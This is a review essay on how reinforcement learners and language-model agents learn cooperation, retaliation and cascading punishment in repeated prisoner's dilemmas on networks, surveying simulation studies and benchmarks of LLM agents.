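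Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a similar problem among agents that gathered berries in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). One type of berry was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the poison cut the agent's reward for every later berry from 4 to 1. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry also marked the agent. Others could then hit it with a beam that took 35 points from it and gave 15 to the agent that fired.

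The agents did better with the taboo on the poisonous berry, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. But they could learn to obey the taboo only after the group had learned to punish reliably. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry helped them learn both to punish and to obey, which Köster and colleagues attribute to the extra practice.

In the favour game, too, an agent gains by punishing, and an experimenter could give agents extra practice by starting some training games on a ring that is already broken. This would teach them to pass a punishment on, but not to help while the ring is intact.

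Another solution is to train the punishers first. The computer players that Gallo and colleagues, and Duffy and Xie, gave their human participants served this purpose. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) similarly trains an agent to reciprocate, freezes it, and pairs it with independent learners that would otherwise fail to cooperate. The learners then cooperate, and the method also works when both sides are still learning.

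Differences in learning speed can have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes simulated populations in which slow learners go on reciprocating while the others adapt. When the researchers disturbed the strategies of a random part of the population, cooperation always recovered if learning speeds varied and never did if all agents learned at the same speed.

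Weis and colleagues relied on varied partners instead. Because their agents could adapt within an episode, partners could extort them by making them worse off if they refused to cooperate. As the agents learned to extort one another, they ended up cooperating.

These methods rely on the agent that suffers a defection to respond to it. On a ring, one well-trained partner is not enough. If Ana refuses to help Ben, she loses her link with Dan only if the punishment passes through Ben, Carla and Dan, and any of them can stop it by continuing to help.

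### Learning from a loss that cannot be undone

Once the ring in the favour game has collapsed, Ana can learn nothing more from it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the general difficulty with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result, because the agent can find out only by choosing, and it cannot undo its choice.

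*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) describes a Q-learner playing against grim trigger. In a single endless game, the learner's first defection permanently ends its partner's cooperation, so the learner experiences cooperation too rarely for its estimates to reach their true values. With a discount factor of only 0.2, it should always have defected, but it learned to play grim trigger itself. Too little experience can therefore make a learner cooperate when it should defect.

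Resets solve this by restoring the network after each collapse, though Ana would need many resets. Suppose she is in a triangle with fully trained neighbours and already knows what two links are worth. After she refuses Ben, there is a two in three chance that Carla never does her another favour, and otherwise she receives at least one more. She therefore learns little from a single collapse. She would need to see roughly 160 to be reasonably sure that her remaining link is worth 70 on average, and not the 89 at which refusing would break even.

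Resets may be available in a laboratory but not afterwards. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) therefore proposes judging learning algorithms partly by how they use resets. Without resets, the agent needs another source of information about irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor whenever a situation is unfamiliar. They prove that its average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks less and less often. Ana would ask before her first refusal, and a mentor who understood cascades would tell her to help.

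Their proof assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and that what an agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Neither assumption fits a network of learners very well. The other agents change as they learn, and networks that look alike may require opposite actions. For example, cooperation holds in the ring of four but not in the same ring with a diagonal, so Ana could easily apply the mentor's advice to the wrong network.

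Simulated practice also avoids destroying real links, provided the simulated neighbours respond as the real ones will. Suppose b = 100, δ = 0.9 and each refusal in the simulation takes three periods. The delay in a triangle is then six periods, and a favour costing 150 meets the delay condition. If real neighbours take four periods each, the delay is eight, and the highest cost at which punishment can deter refusal falls to 143. If the agent keeps helping as it learned to in the simulation, each favour will cost it more than it would lose by refusing.

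## What reinforcement learners do in pairs and on networks

A cascade requires agents that stop helping after someone fails to help them. The simplest setting in which to look for them is a pair of learners, and most research on learning in the prisoner's dilemma concerns pairs.

### Which retaliating strategies can last

Suppose each player remembers only what both did in the last round. There are four possible last rounds, and a strategy without randomness picks an action for each, so there are 16 strategies. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* goes through all of them and asks whether a learner with accurate estimates would keep the strategy against a partner who also uses it. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, and T the payoff from defecting on a cooperator. Three strategies pass:

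- Always defect passes at any discount factor.
- Grim trigger with one round of memory, which cooperates only if both players did so last time, passes if δ is above (T − R)/(T − P).
- Win-stay, lose-shift passes if δ is above (T − R)/(R − P).

With the payoffs used so far, the threshold for grim trigger is still one half. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift is 1, and no discount factor exceeds 1. This strategy punishes for a single round and then forgives. A player who defects therefore gets 2 and then 0 instead of 1 and 1, which is the same total but received sooner. If defecting on a cooperator brings only 1.2, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift falls to 0.2.

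Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, fails because a patient player would not want to carry out the threat to retaliate. After one defection, two players who use tit-for-tat take turns defecting. A patient player would do better to let the defection pass and return to mutual cooperation.

The next table gives the true values for a game in which R is 4, P is 1, T is 6 and cooperating with a defector brings 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

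| Strategy of both players | Last round | Value of the prescribed action | Value of the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Same moves | 40 | 39.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Different moves | 37 | 33.3 |
| Grim trigger | Both cooperated | 40 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | Anything else | 10 | 9 |
| Always defect | Anything | 10 | 9 |

The size of the gap does not affect a calculating player, but chance can push a learner across a small gap. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore compare the gaps at the different equilibria to predict whether learners will spend more time cooperating or defecting. When tested against simulations, the predictions had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means no errors.

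### How two learners come to cooperate

In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved that Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Their two players share a single Q-table. In the simplest case they never explore, and the process runs as follows with the payoffs in the table:

1. Both defect and receive 1 per round. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10, the value of defecting forever.
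2. Their estimate for cooperating in the same situation started higher, say at 20. Once the estimate for defecting drops below 20, both switch to cooperation in the same round.
3. After a round of mutual cooperation their table still favours defecting, so they alternate between the two. Defecting as part of this alternation is worth about 24.2, and their estimate for it falls towards that figure.
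4. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started higher again, say at 30. When the estimate for defecting falls below 30, they cooperate in every round from then on.

The proof therefore requires starting values that are optimistic, within limits. Here the first starting value must lie between 10 and 24.2, and the second between 24.2 and 40.

The players read the same table, so they always make the same move and learn to cooperate without ever seeing a defection punished. Their final strategy would punish a lone defection, but the entries that prescribe this punishment are left over from the always-defect strategy they started with.

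Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to learners that explore, if their exploration and learning rates are small. In their simulations, no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 reached cooperation. They also trained a neural network, first against a player who moved at random and then against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. The network reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

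Learners that share a table avoid the main risk of cooperating first, which is that the partner keeps defecting. Separate learners face that risk, but in the simulations that Zheng and colleagues review, they still came to cooperate through win-stay, lose-shift when they kept much of their past experience and gave enough weight to future rewards.

Learners' starting values can outweigh the payoffs. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, studied a game in which cooperating always brings more than defecting. All 1,000 simulated pairs learned to cooperate unconditionally when they began by acting entirely at random. When they instead began with 2% random moves and estimates that favoured cooperating only after mutual defection, 993 pairs kept that strategy, although it makes them defect every other round.

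Learners can also cooperate without any threat of retaliation. A learner with no memory of the last round cannot respond to a defection, yet the simulations in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) still produced cooperation at some settings. Cutting the exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 made cooperation rarer, because it then required payoffs that favoured it more strongly. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains why such cooperation is fragile. In a one-shot game where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff and raises its partner's, mutual defection is the only outcome in which both learners play their best reply, whatever the exploration rate. Cooperation can persist only where the estimates for the two actions are tied. An experimenter has to make one learner defect and observe the other's response to distinguish such cooperation from deterrence.

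### Price cuts and shaped opponents

Economists were looking for learned retaliation before 2020, because sellers who punish one another's price cuts can keep prices high without agreeing to. Bertrand and colleagues credit Calvano and colleagues, and Klein, with showing in simulated markets that Q-learners can sustain high prices this way. They also cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose after pricing software spread, but only where several competitors used it. That pattern fits learned retaliation, though margins alone are not enough to tell how the programs responded to a price cut. Den Boer and colleagues dispute the simulations, arguing that the learners took implausibly long to reach high prices.

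*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) examines which outcomes learners can reach. It shows that for any payoffs the folk theorem says patient players can sustain, there is an equilibrium with roughly those payoffs that learners will very probably reach if they start close enough to it. Learning therefore does not narrow down the many possible equilibria. Which one the learners reach depends on where they start and on the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it.

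In opponent shaping, an agent tries to influence what its partner ends up learning. The best-known early method, LOLA, dates from 2018. A LOLA agent predicts how its behaviour will change what its partner learns, and adjusts accordingly. For example, it might retaliate because doing so will teach its partner to cooperate. LOLA needs a model of the partner's learning rule. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained in 2026 did not need one, because training with varied co-players taught them to shape partners that adapt within an episode.

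### Patience, exploration and the pull of each equilibrium

In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) measured basins of attraction directly. Their learners keep their behaviour fixed for a long batch of rounds, estimate the value of each action against the partner's current behaviour, and then move their old estimates part of the way towards the new ones. The learners distinguish only whether both players cooperated in the last round or at least one defected, which keeps the mathematics manageable. In this version, grim trigger and always defect can both be stable, but the learners cannot play win-stay, lose-shift.

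Exploration changes the conditions under which grim trigger is stable. The table applies their formulas to the usual payoffs and to those from the example with four strangers. In that example the temptation to defect is weaker, since defecting on a cooperator yields 1.2 and cooperating with a defector yields −0.2.

| Exploration rate | Grim trigger is stable with the usual payoffs if δ is | Grim trigger is stable with the weaker temptation if δ is |
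|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.50 | above 0.17 |
| 0.05 | above 0.53 | between 0.18 and 0.94 |
| 0.1 | above 0.57 | between 0.19 and 0.89 |
| 0.2 | above 0.66 | between 0.23 and 0.83 |

The lower limit rises because random defections keep interrupting cooperation and make it less valuable. With the usual payoffs, no learner is patient enough if the exploration rate is above 0.44. The upper limit comes from the same difficulty that Ben had among strangers. After a defection, a very patient learner does not carry out the punishment. It would rather cooperate, at a small loss, in the hope that its partner happens to explore in the same round and mutual cooperation resumes. Above the upper limit, always defect is the only equilibrium left.

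Between the limits, the learners could end up in either equilibrium. If they switched straight to their best reply after each batch, they would end up playing grim trigger from a quarter of all starting points, because grim trigger is the best reply only to itself. If they move gradually, that share can be anything between 1/16 and 3/4.

To see why, suppose Ana always defects and Ben plays grim trigger. Each would do better by switching to the other's strategy, so the pair ends up with grim trigger if Ana switches first and with constant defection if Ben does. With the usual payoffs, δ at 0.9 and almost no exploration, Ana's estimates move towards a gap of 8 in favour of cooperating after mutual cooperation. Ben's move towards a gap of only 1 in favour of defecting, so Ana usually switches first. With very small steps, the pair reaches grim trigger from about 94% of such starting points,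 compared with half if both jump. Small steps would favour defection if Ben's gap were the larger one.

Martucci and colleagues also prove that their learners reach an equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that the batches are long enough and that agents who switch to their best replies one at a time can always reach an equilibrium of the game. After each batch, each learner has some chance of leaving its estimates unchanged, which lets one agent adapt while the others stay the same.

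No guarantee of this kind covers every game. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs rationally and choose best replies to them eventually play almost as in an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their beliefs never give zero probability to something the others' strategies can produce. That condition is hard to ensure when everyone is still learning. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied simpler rules, smooth and deterministic, under which each player adjusts without using the others' payoffs. They showed that no such rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Ordinary Q-learners also do not use one another's payoffs, but they may still reach equilibrium in a particular game, and the prisoner's dilemma is among the easier ones.

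Exploration can also help cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies two learning agents whose actions affect their surroundings. An agent that cooperates loses 1, and its partner gains 5. If either defects, both fall into a barren state where they earn nothing and have a 5% chance of getting out each round. The agents receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, and a larger bonus makes them explore more.

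With a discount factor of 0.9 and a small bonus, pairs ended up cooperating from only about half of the starting points. Pairs that began strongly inclined to defect stayed that way. A moderate bonus weakened that inclination, and every pair that started with some chance of taking each action ended up cooperating. Larger bonuses also weakened the inclination to cooperate.

This result depends on two conditions that the favour game lacks. The environment automatically punishes every defection, so neither player has to learn to retaliate. The barren state also ends eventually, which matters because the derivation assumes that players keep returning to every state, and they can't do that once a link is lost forever.

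### Learning to pay for punishment

Learners have trouble with punishments that, unlike refusing a favour, reduce the punisher's own reward. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) let agents give up some of their reward to fine one another. When they simply added fining to the actions of standard independent learners, cooperation often failed to develop. The learners did not find an effective way to punish, and the agents they fined did not connect the fines with their own behaviour.

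An artificial reward for punishing can also backfire. In a game where each agent should collect only coins of its own colour, one such method led both agents to punish every action, and neither learned to collect coins. LOLA agents did better in this game but still took some of each other's coins.

In Tang and colleagues' own method, a neural network first learns which of a partner's actions would hurt the agent most, and the agent treats these as defections. A formula then sets a fine in proportion to the harm, and makes fines less likely if earlier ones have not reduced the partner's defections. In one of their games, five players can each put 1 into a pot, which triples before they share it equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines anyone who keeps the money, a player does better by contributing once each fine exceeds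 0.1. In the simulations, every agent contributed when the fine was 0.3 or more, at every cost of punishing tested. At 0.2, they all contributed only if the cost was low.

The formula decides when the agents in this method issue fines, so they never have to learn that punishing is worthwhile. The experiments show that learners respond to prompt, reliable punishment, but not whether self-interested learners would keep providing it.

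### Thirty-two learners on a network

Earlier studies placed learners on grids, where each played with its nearest neighbours. Zheng and colleagues report one study in which the grid helped cooperation only if agents both played and learned within overlapping neighbourhoods. Another study, which used neural networks, found that clusters of cooperators grew as the discount factor rose, until everyone cooperated. All agents on a grid have the same number of neighbours, so these studies provide little evidence about the effect of the network's shape.

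Son, Hailes and Musolesi varied the shape in August 2026. For *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* they put 32 deep Q-learners on fixed networks of three kinds and generated 100 networks of each kind:

- In Erdős–Rényi networks, every pair of agents has the same probability of being linked. It ranged from 0.1 to 1.
- Watts–Strogatz networks start as a ring in which each agent is linked to its four nearest neighbours. A share of the links, anywhere from none to all, then moves to random places.
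- Barabási–Albert networks grow as new agents join, each bringing between one and four links. Newcomers prefer agents that already have many links, so hubs form.

Each player got 0.2 for mutual cooperation and −0.2 for mutual defection. When one agent defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 0.3 and the cooperator −0.3. Before playing a randomly drawn neighbour, an agent saw only that neighbour's previous action, regardless of whom the neighbour had played. Son and colleagues ran each network for 100,000 rounds and measured how often both players defected in the last 100.

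The outcome followed the average path length, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

| Network | Short paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | Below 2.5: over 80% mutual defection, with one exception | Few networks this sparse |
| Watts–Strogatz | Below 3: mutual defection reached over 90% | Above 3.5: under 60% |
| Barabási–Albert | Below 2.5: often over 80% | Above 3: no more than 60% |

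Most Erdős–Rényi networks with a linking probability above 0.2 ended in complete mutual defection. Adding links to the Barabási–Albert networks also increased defection. The sparse networks had up to 60% mutual defection, but they kept much more cooperation than the dense ones.

Son and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that an agent with many neighbours often meets partners with different strategies in succession, which they compare to caring less about the future. Against a partner that always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating forever is worth 20 and defecting forever is worth −19.5 at a discount factor of 0.99, but the two are worth the same at 0.2. This reason cannot explain the Watts–Strogatz networks, where moving links leaves the average number of neighbours unchanged. For those networks they give the second reason, which is that shorter paths let a defecting strategy reach everybody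 in fewer steps.

What the agents could see probably matters as much as the network. An agent that observes only its partner's last action has four possible strategies. It can always cooperate, always defect, copy that action or do the opposite. The three strategies that two Q-learners can settle on are always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. The last two also require an agent to know its own last action, so these agents could use only always defect.

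The payoffs explain why copying does not last. Defecting gains an agent 0.1 now, but loses it 0.5 in the next meeting if that partner is a retaliator, because the partner then defects instead of cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperating therefore earns more if at least a little over a fifth of the agent's possible next partners are retaliators. This calculation does not depend on what the current partner did last time, so an agent surrounded by enough retaliators does best to cooperate with everyone and never retaliate. Once many agents have learned this, too few retaliators remain, and defecting earns more again.

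The calculation changes if the current partner is likely to be the next one as well. Suppose Ana has two neighbours, one who always defects and one who retaliates. A partner that has just defected is probably the first, and she may well meet it again next, when her good behaviour will earn her nothing. A partner that has just cooperated is probably the second. Ana therefore has a reason to copy her partner's last move. With twenty neighbours, she can infer almost nothing about her next partner from her present one. This could partly explain why sparse networks kept more cooperation, although Son and colleagues did not test it.

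Even a population of only retaliators would not sustain cooperation. When two of them meet, each copies the other's last action, so a stray defection passes from one to the other without multiplying or dying out, much like the defections that circulated on Nava and Piccione's ring. Random moves add defections faster than they remove them until about half of all actions are defections.

### Choosing partners and knowing who they are

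Son and colleagues also let the agents choose whom to play. Any two of the 32 could now play each other, and each agent had a second set of neural networks that learned to pick a partner based on the candidates' recent actions. They ran every version 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

When agents could choose their partners, mutual cooperation became the most common outcome, whether they saw one, five or ten of a candidate's past actions. With random matching, densely linked networks had mostly ended in mutual defection. Choice helps because agents prefer partners that have been cooperating. Exploiters also prefer these partners, but some of them are retaliators, and a single past action does not reveal which.

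Cooperation took longer to peak when agents saw more past actions. It peaked after about 50,000 rounds when they saw one, and after about 100,000 when they saw five or ten. A longer record usually shows some defections by a retaliator but almost none by an unconditional cooperator, so exploiters can pick out the easiest victims and move on to others when a victim learns to retaliate.

Showing agents their partner's identity reduced cooperation more. When agents saw one past action and an identity number, mutual cooperation rose to about 40% of meetings, then fell to 20% and kept falling. When they saw five or ten past actions and an identity number, mutual cooperation ended above 50%, a result that could not be distinguished in the data from the results without identities.

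Son and colleagues attribute the harm to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it mostly meets the one partner it has selected and only has to learn how to treat that partner. A cooperator attracts many partners and must learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploits it. A longer record lets agents respond to what a partner has done instead of who it is, so what they learn from one exploiter applies to the next.

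People showed the reverse pattern in Camera and Casari's experiment, where they cooperated more when they could see who had done what. Those participants presumably understood from the start that someone who can be identified can be punished for past actions. An untrained network receives an identity only as a string of digits, and has to learn what each string means by being exploited.

### Dense networks and cliques

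In Ali and Miller's theory, cliques enforce cooperation best, while the densest networks in these simulations did worst. These findings are compatible, partly because Ali and Miller fix the maximum number of partners an agent may have and ask how best to arrange the links, whereas agents in the denser Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert networks had more partners. Son and colleagues also did not set out to generate networks made up of separate small cliques, the best arrangement in the theory.

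The Watts–Strogatz networks do hold the average number of partners constant, and the results on them favour the theory, if anything. Half of the pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other before any links move, but only about one pair in eight is once all the links have moved. Moving links therefore breaks up triangles as well as shortening paths, and the networks that kept more cooperation also had more triangles. The simulations don't show whether the triangles or the path lengths mattered.

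The sparsest Barabási–Albert networks were among those with less mutual defection, which is evidence against cascades as the cause. Each newcomer to these networks brings only one link, so they are trees and have no rings, and a punishment could not have travelled round a ring back to the defector. In the favour game, no tree could sustain cooperation if two links had to be at stake, and in Ali and Miller's model a tree does no better than separate pairs.

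The learners in the simulation also lacked the memory that the theory relies on. Ali and Miller's agents remember being cheated and shirk with all their partners afterwards. A learner could see its current partner's last action, but the partner's next action replaced that record, and no learner could find out anything about a third party. Defection also could not end a link, so an agent could defect on the same neighbour repeatedly and still meet it again.

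The study therefore tests how retaliation between neighbours fares when partners keep changing. It does not test whether the prospect of losing further relationships can deter learners, or whether they can trace a late loss to an early refusal. Son and colleagues leave networks that change over time to future work. In Tang and colleagues' berry-gathering task, harvesting a forbidden berry permanently cuts the value of the common berries from 3 to 1, but the damage is to a shared resource, not a relationship.

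A fair test of the clique result would give every agent the same number of partners and enough memory to keep punishing a partner for a past defection. For example, 32 learners could play in eight separate groups of four, and then on a single network in which everyone still has three partners but no agent's partners are linked to each other. To test the cascade, a refusal would also have to delete the link between the two agents.

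## What language-model agents do on networks

Unlike a Q-learner, a language-model agent can work out from the rules in its prompt where a cascade would end, without first causing one. The students in Singapore struggled with this, but an agent that can run code can calculate it easily. The quilt of four triangles has 12 links, so there are only 4,096 possible sets of surviving links, and a short program could run Jackson and colleagues' procedure on all of them. Predicting what the agent's partners will do is harder.

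### Foreseeing a cascade and trusting others to carry it out

Suppose Ana is in a triangle where a favour costs 110 and each link is worth 100. If she helps Ben, she thinks the triangle will last with probability s, and that otherwise she will lose both links. If she refuses, she loses the link with Ben at once and the link with Carla with probability r. Ignoring delays, she should help if

200s − 110 ≥ 100(1 − r)

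If she is certain that the triangle will last, she should help even if she puts the chance of punishment at only 10%. If s is 0.8, she should help only if r is at least 0.5. If s is 0.55, she should help only if punishment is certain. An agent can therefore understand the cascade and still refuse to help, because it doubts that the others will punish or because it expects the triangle to collapse anyway.

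Both doubts are reasonable for language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in pairs and found that their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that does not know which model its partner runs on therefore knows little about s or r.

### How far ahead the models look

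Games with a known last round help show whether cooperation depends on fear of retaliation. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and at least 54% through the ninth, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated close to 100% of the time in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the tenth.

Gemini's collapse suggests that it cooperated because of how its partners would respond. But reasoning backward from the last round would have led it to defect in the earlier rounds too. It may have looked only one step ahead, or it may have expected some partners to cooperate to the end, as Claude often did. Claude's cooperation must depend partly on something other than deterrence. An agent like Claude would seldom start a cascade, but if it goes on helping after a partner defects, it will also stop cascades that others start. These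 were leading models in early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, very small by late-2026 standards. Three had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. One of these, Qwen3-8B, often estimated the probability p that its partner would cooperate, calculated an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating and 4p + 1 for defecting, and defected. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores the main reason to cooperate, which is that defecting will lower p in later rounds.

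Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B cooperated 80 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, up from 53. The model could evidently reason about later rounds but had not done so unprompted.

The two models without reasoning training had the opposite weakness of barely retaliating. Llama-3.1-8B was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Punishment would never spread all the way around a ring of such agents.

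Jung and colleagues also tested whether agents learn to defect earlier over repeated matches, as people often do after a few games end badly. Five agents repeatedly played ten-round matches in every pairing. Partners were anonymous, and the agents were given a running count of past cooperation and defection. The first defection did not come steadily earlier. Agents often defected once and then returned to cooperation, so the timing of the first defection was a poor indicator of whether cooperation was unravelling. When the researchers told two of the five agents to always cooperate, the others cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were not.

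*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that such declines might be missing because the agents do not revise their beliefs about others as a game goes on. If so, an agent that has just lost a link may keep treating its other partners as though nothing had changed.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measures beliefs more directly, using simple classifiers trained to read a model's inferences about its opponent from its internal activity. These inferences were usually more accurate than the model's own statements, but they became less accurate when they required several steps. Responding optimally to them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. These results are discouraging for cascades, which need several steps of inference and then a choice that follows from them. However, the prompt for the repeated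 games asked only for the chosen action, so the agents could not write out their reasoning or run code. The main experiments also used open models from 2024 and 2025 with at most 70 billion parameters.

Theoretical results are more encouraging for agents that do plan. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's result on rational learning to agents that choose less exactly. Such an agent picks one guess about the others' strategies at random, favoring more probable guesses, and plays a good long-run reply to it. Kang proves that under suitable conditions these agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Agents that predict and reply to only the next move are guaranteed only an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection. Simulations with Qwen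 3.5-27B, a small model from 2026, agreed with both predictions.

Kang's proof assumes that everyone sees every action, as in the favour game. It also covers only what actually happens in play, so if nobody ever refuses, the agents need not learn what would follow a refusal. Two groups could therefore cooperate equally well even if only one of them would respond to a refusal with a cascade of punishment.

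### When partners change

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating foresight from trust. It tested six models from 2024 or 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four kinds of social dilemma under several arrangements. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

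| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game | 7% |
| Repeated with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners each round, with their records visible | 32% |
| The same, with the records of their past partners too | 23% |
| A mediator that agents can let choose for them | 70% |
| Contracts that move payments between agents | 80% |

Full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every arrangement except the single game, and simple strategies are enough to sustain it. But when partners changed, 58% of the agents' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what others intended or would do. Contracts and mediators reduce the need for trust by changing the payments or tying one agent's action to another's. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a similar result in a marketplace of 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than costly sanctions or a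 court.

When partners changed, the agents in *CoopEval* punished defectors, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. This punishment could spread, because an agent that punishes a defector then has a defection on its own record, and its next partner cannot tell from the shorter records that the defection was a punishment. The longer records could show this, but agents that saw them cooperated even less.

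Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma from 70% to 90%. With a fixed partner this made little difference, as expected, since grim trigger can sustain cooperation at anything above 50% with their payoffs. With changing partners, agents cooperated less when another round was more likely, even though they had more to lose by defecting, so fear of future losses cannot explain the drop.

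### The same averages from different rules

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large earlier experiment with language models in place of people. One network was a lattice of 625 agents with four neighbours each. The other had 604 agents with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Each round, an agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs, then chose either to cooperate with all of them or to defect against all of them. It received 7 from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected and the neighbour cooperated, and nothing if the neighbour defected. The prompts called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make it harder for the models to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

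The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice, all from 2025 or earlier and much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The models settled at very different levels of cooperation, with Qwen3-32B the most cooperative. Versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. The table gives the average share of rounds in which an individual cooperated, with the standard deviation across individuals in brackets.

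| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Varied network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The agents' averages were fairly close to people's, partly because the researchers chose the model for its resemblance to people. The individual agents varied much less than people did, and they followed different rules. Their cooperation often depended more steeply than people's on what their neighbours had just done. On the lattice, agents that had defected in the previous round responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some of the averages closer to people's but did not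 make the rules match.

The rule matters because a cascade consists of reactions to a neighbour's defection. For example, agents could be arranged in a line, each responding only to the agent before it. In one population, every agent cooperates 30% of the time regardless of what the previous agent did. In another, agents cooperate 60% of the time after the previous agent has cooperated and 17% after it has defected, which also averages about 30%. A defection has no effect on later agents in the first population, but in the second it lowers the next agent's chance of cooperating by 43 percentage points, the following agent's by 18 and the third agent's by 8. On Ana's ring of four, the punishment has to pass through three other agents to return to her, so it would hardly deter her even in the second population.

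Comparing cooperation with fixed and changing neighbours roughly tests ordinary deterrence, since an agent has more reason to expect retaliation from neighbours it will meet again. People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated 5 points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice but 5 points less on the varied network. Fixed neighbours therefore did not consistently increase its cooperation, although these figures come from single runs.

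### Do shortcuts let defection travel?

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) placed 50 agents on networks of different shapes and had them play the prisoner's dilemma separately with each neighbour. The agents ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model from 2024, and each was prompted with a description of one of 16 personality types. Qiu reports that shortcuts between distant parts of a network reduce cooperation by letting exploiters reach clusters of cooperators. The table shows the share of links on which both agents cooperated. Clustering is measured from 0 to 1.

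| Network | First 20 rounds | 100 rounds | Average path length | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 52.1% | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 45.6% | 45.6% | 3.64 | 0.34 |
| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 36.7% | 44.4% | 2.97 | 0.14 |
| With hubs | 42.0% | 46.9% | 2.50 | 0.26 |

The two small-world networks fit this explanation over 20 rounds, but over 100 rounds the difference between them almost vanished. The other two networks fit it poorly. The network with hubs had the shortest paths but more cooperation than the small-world network with half its links moved. Qiu attributes the regular network's success to its tight local clusters, but it had the fewest triangles of the four and shorter paths than the first small-world network. Its distinguishing feature may be that every agent has the same number of partners. Qiu found the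 same ranking with other random seeds, and also reports that shortcuts harmed cooperation when the agents ran on Qwen-2.5 or Gemma-3 and in networks of up to 300 agents.

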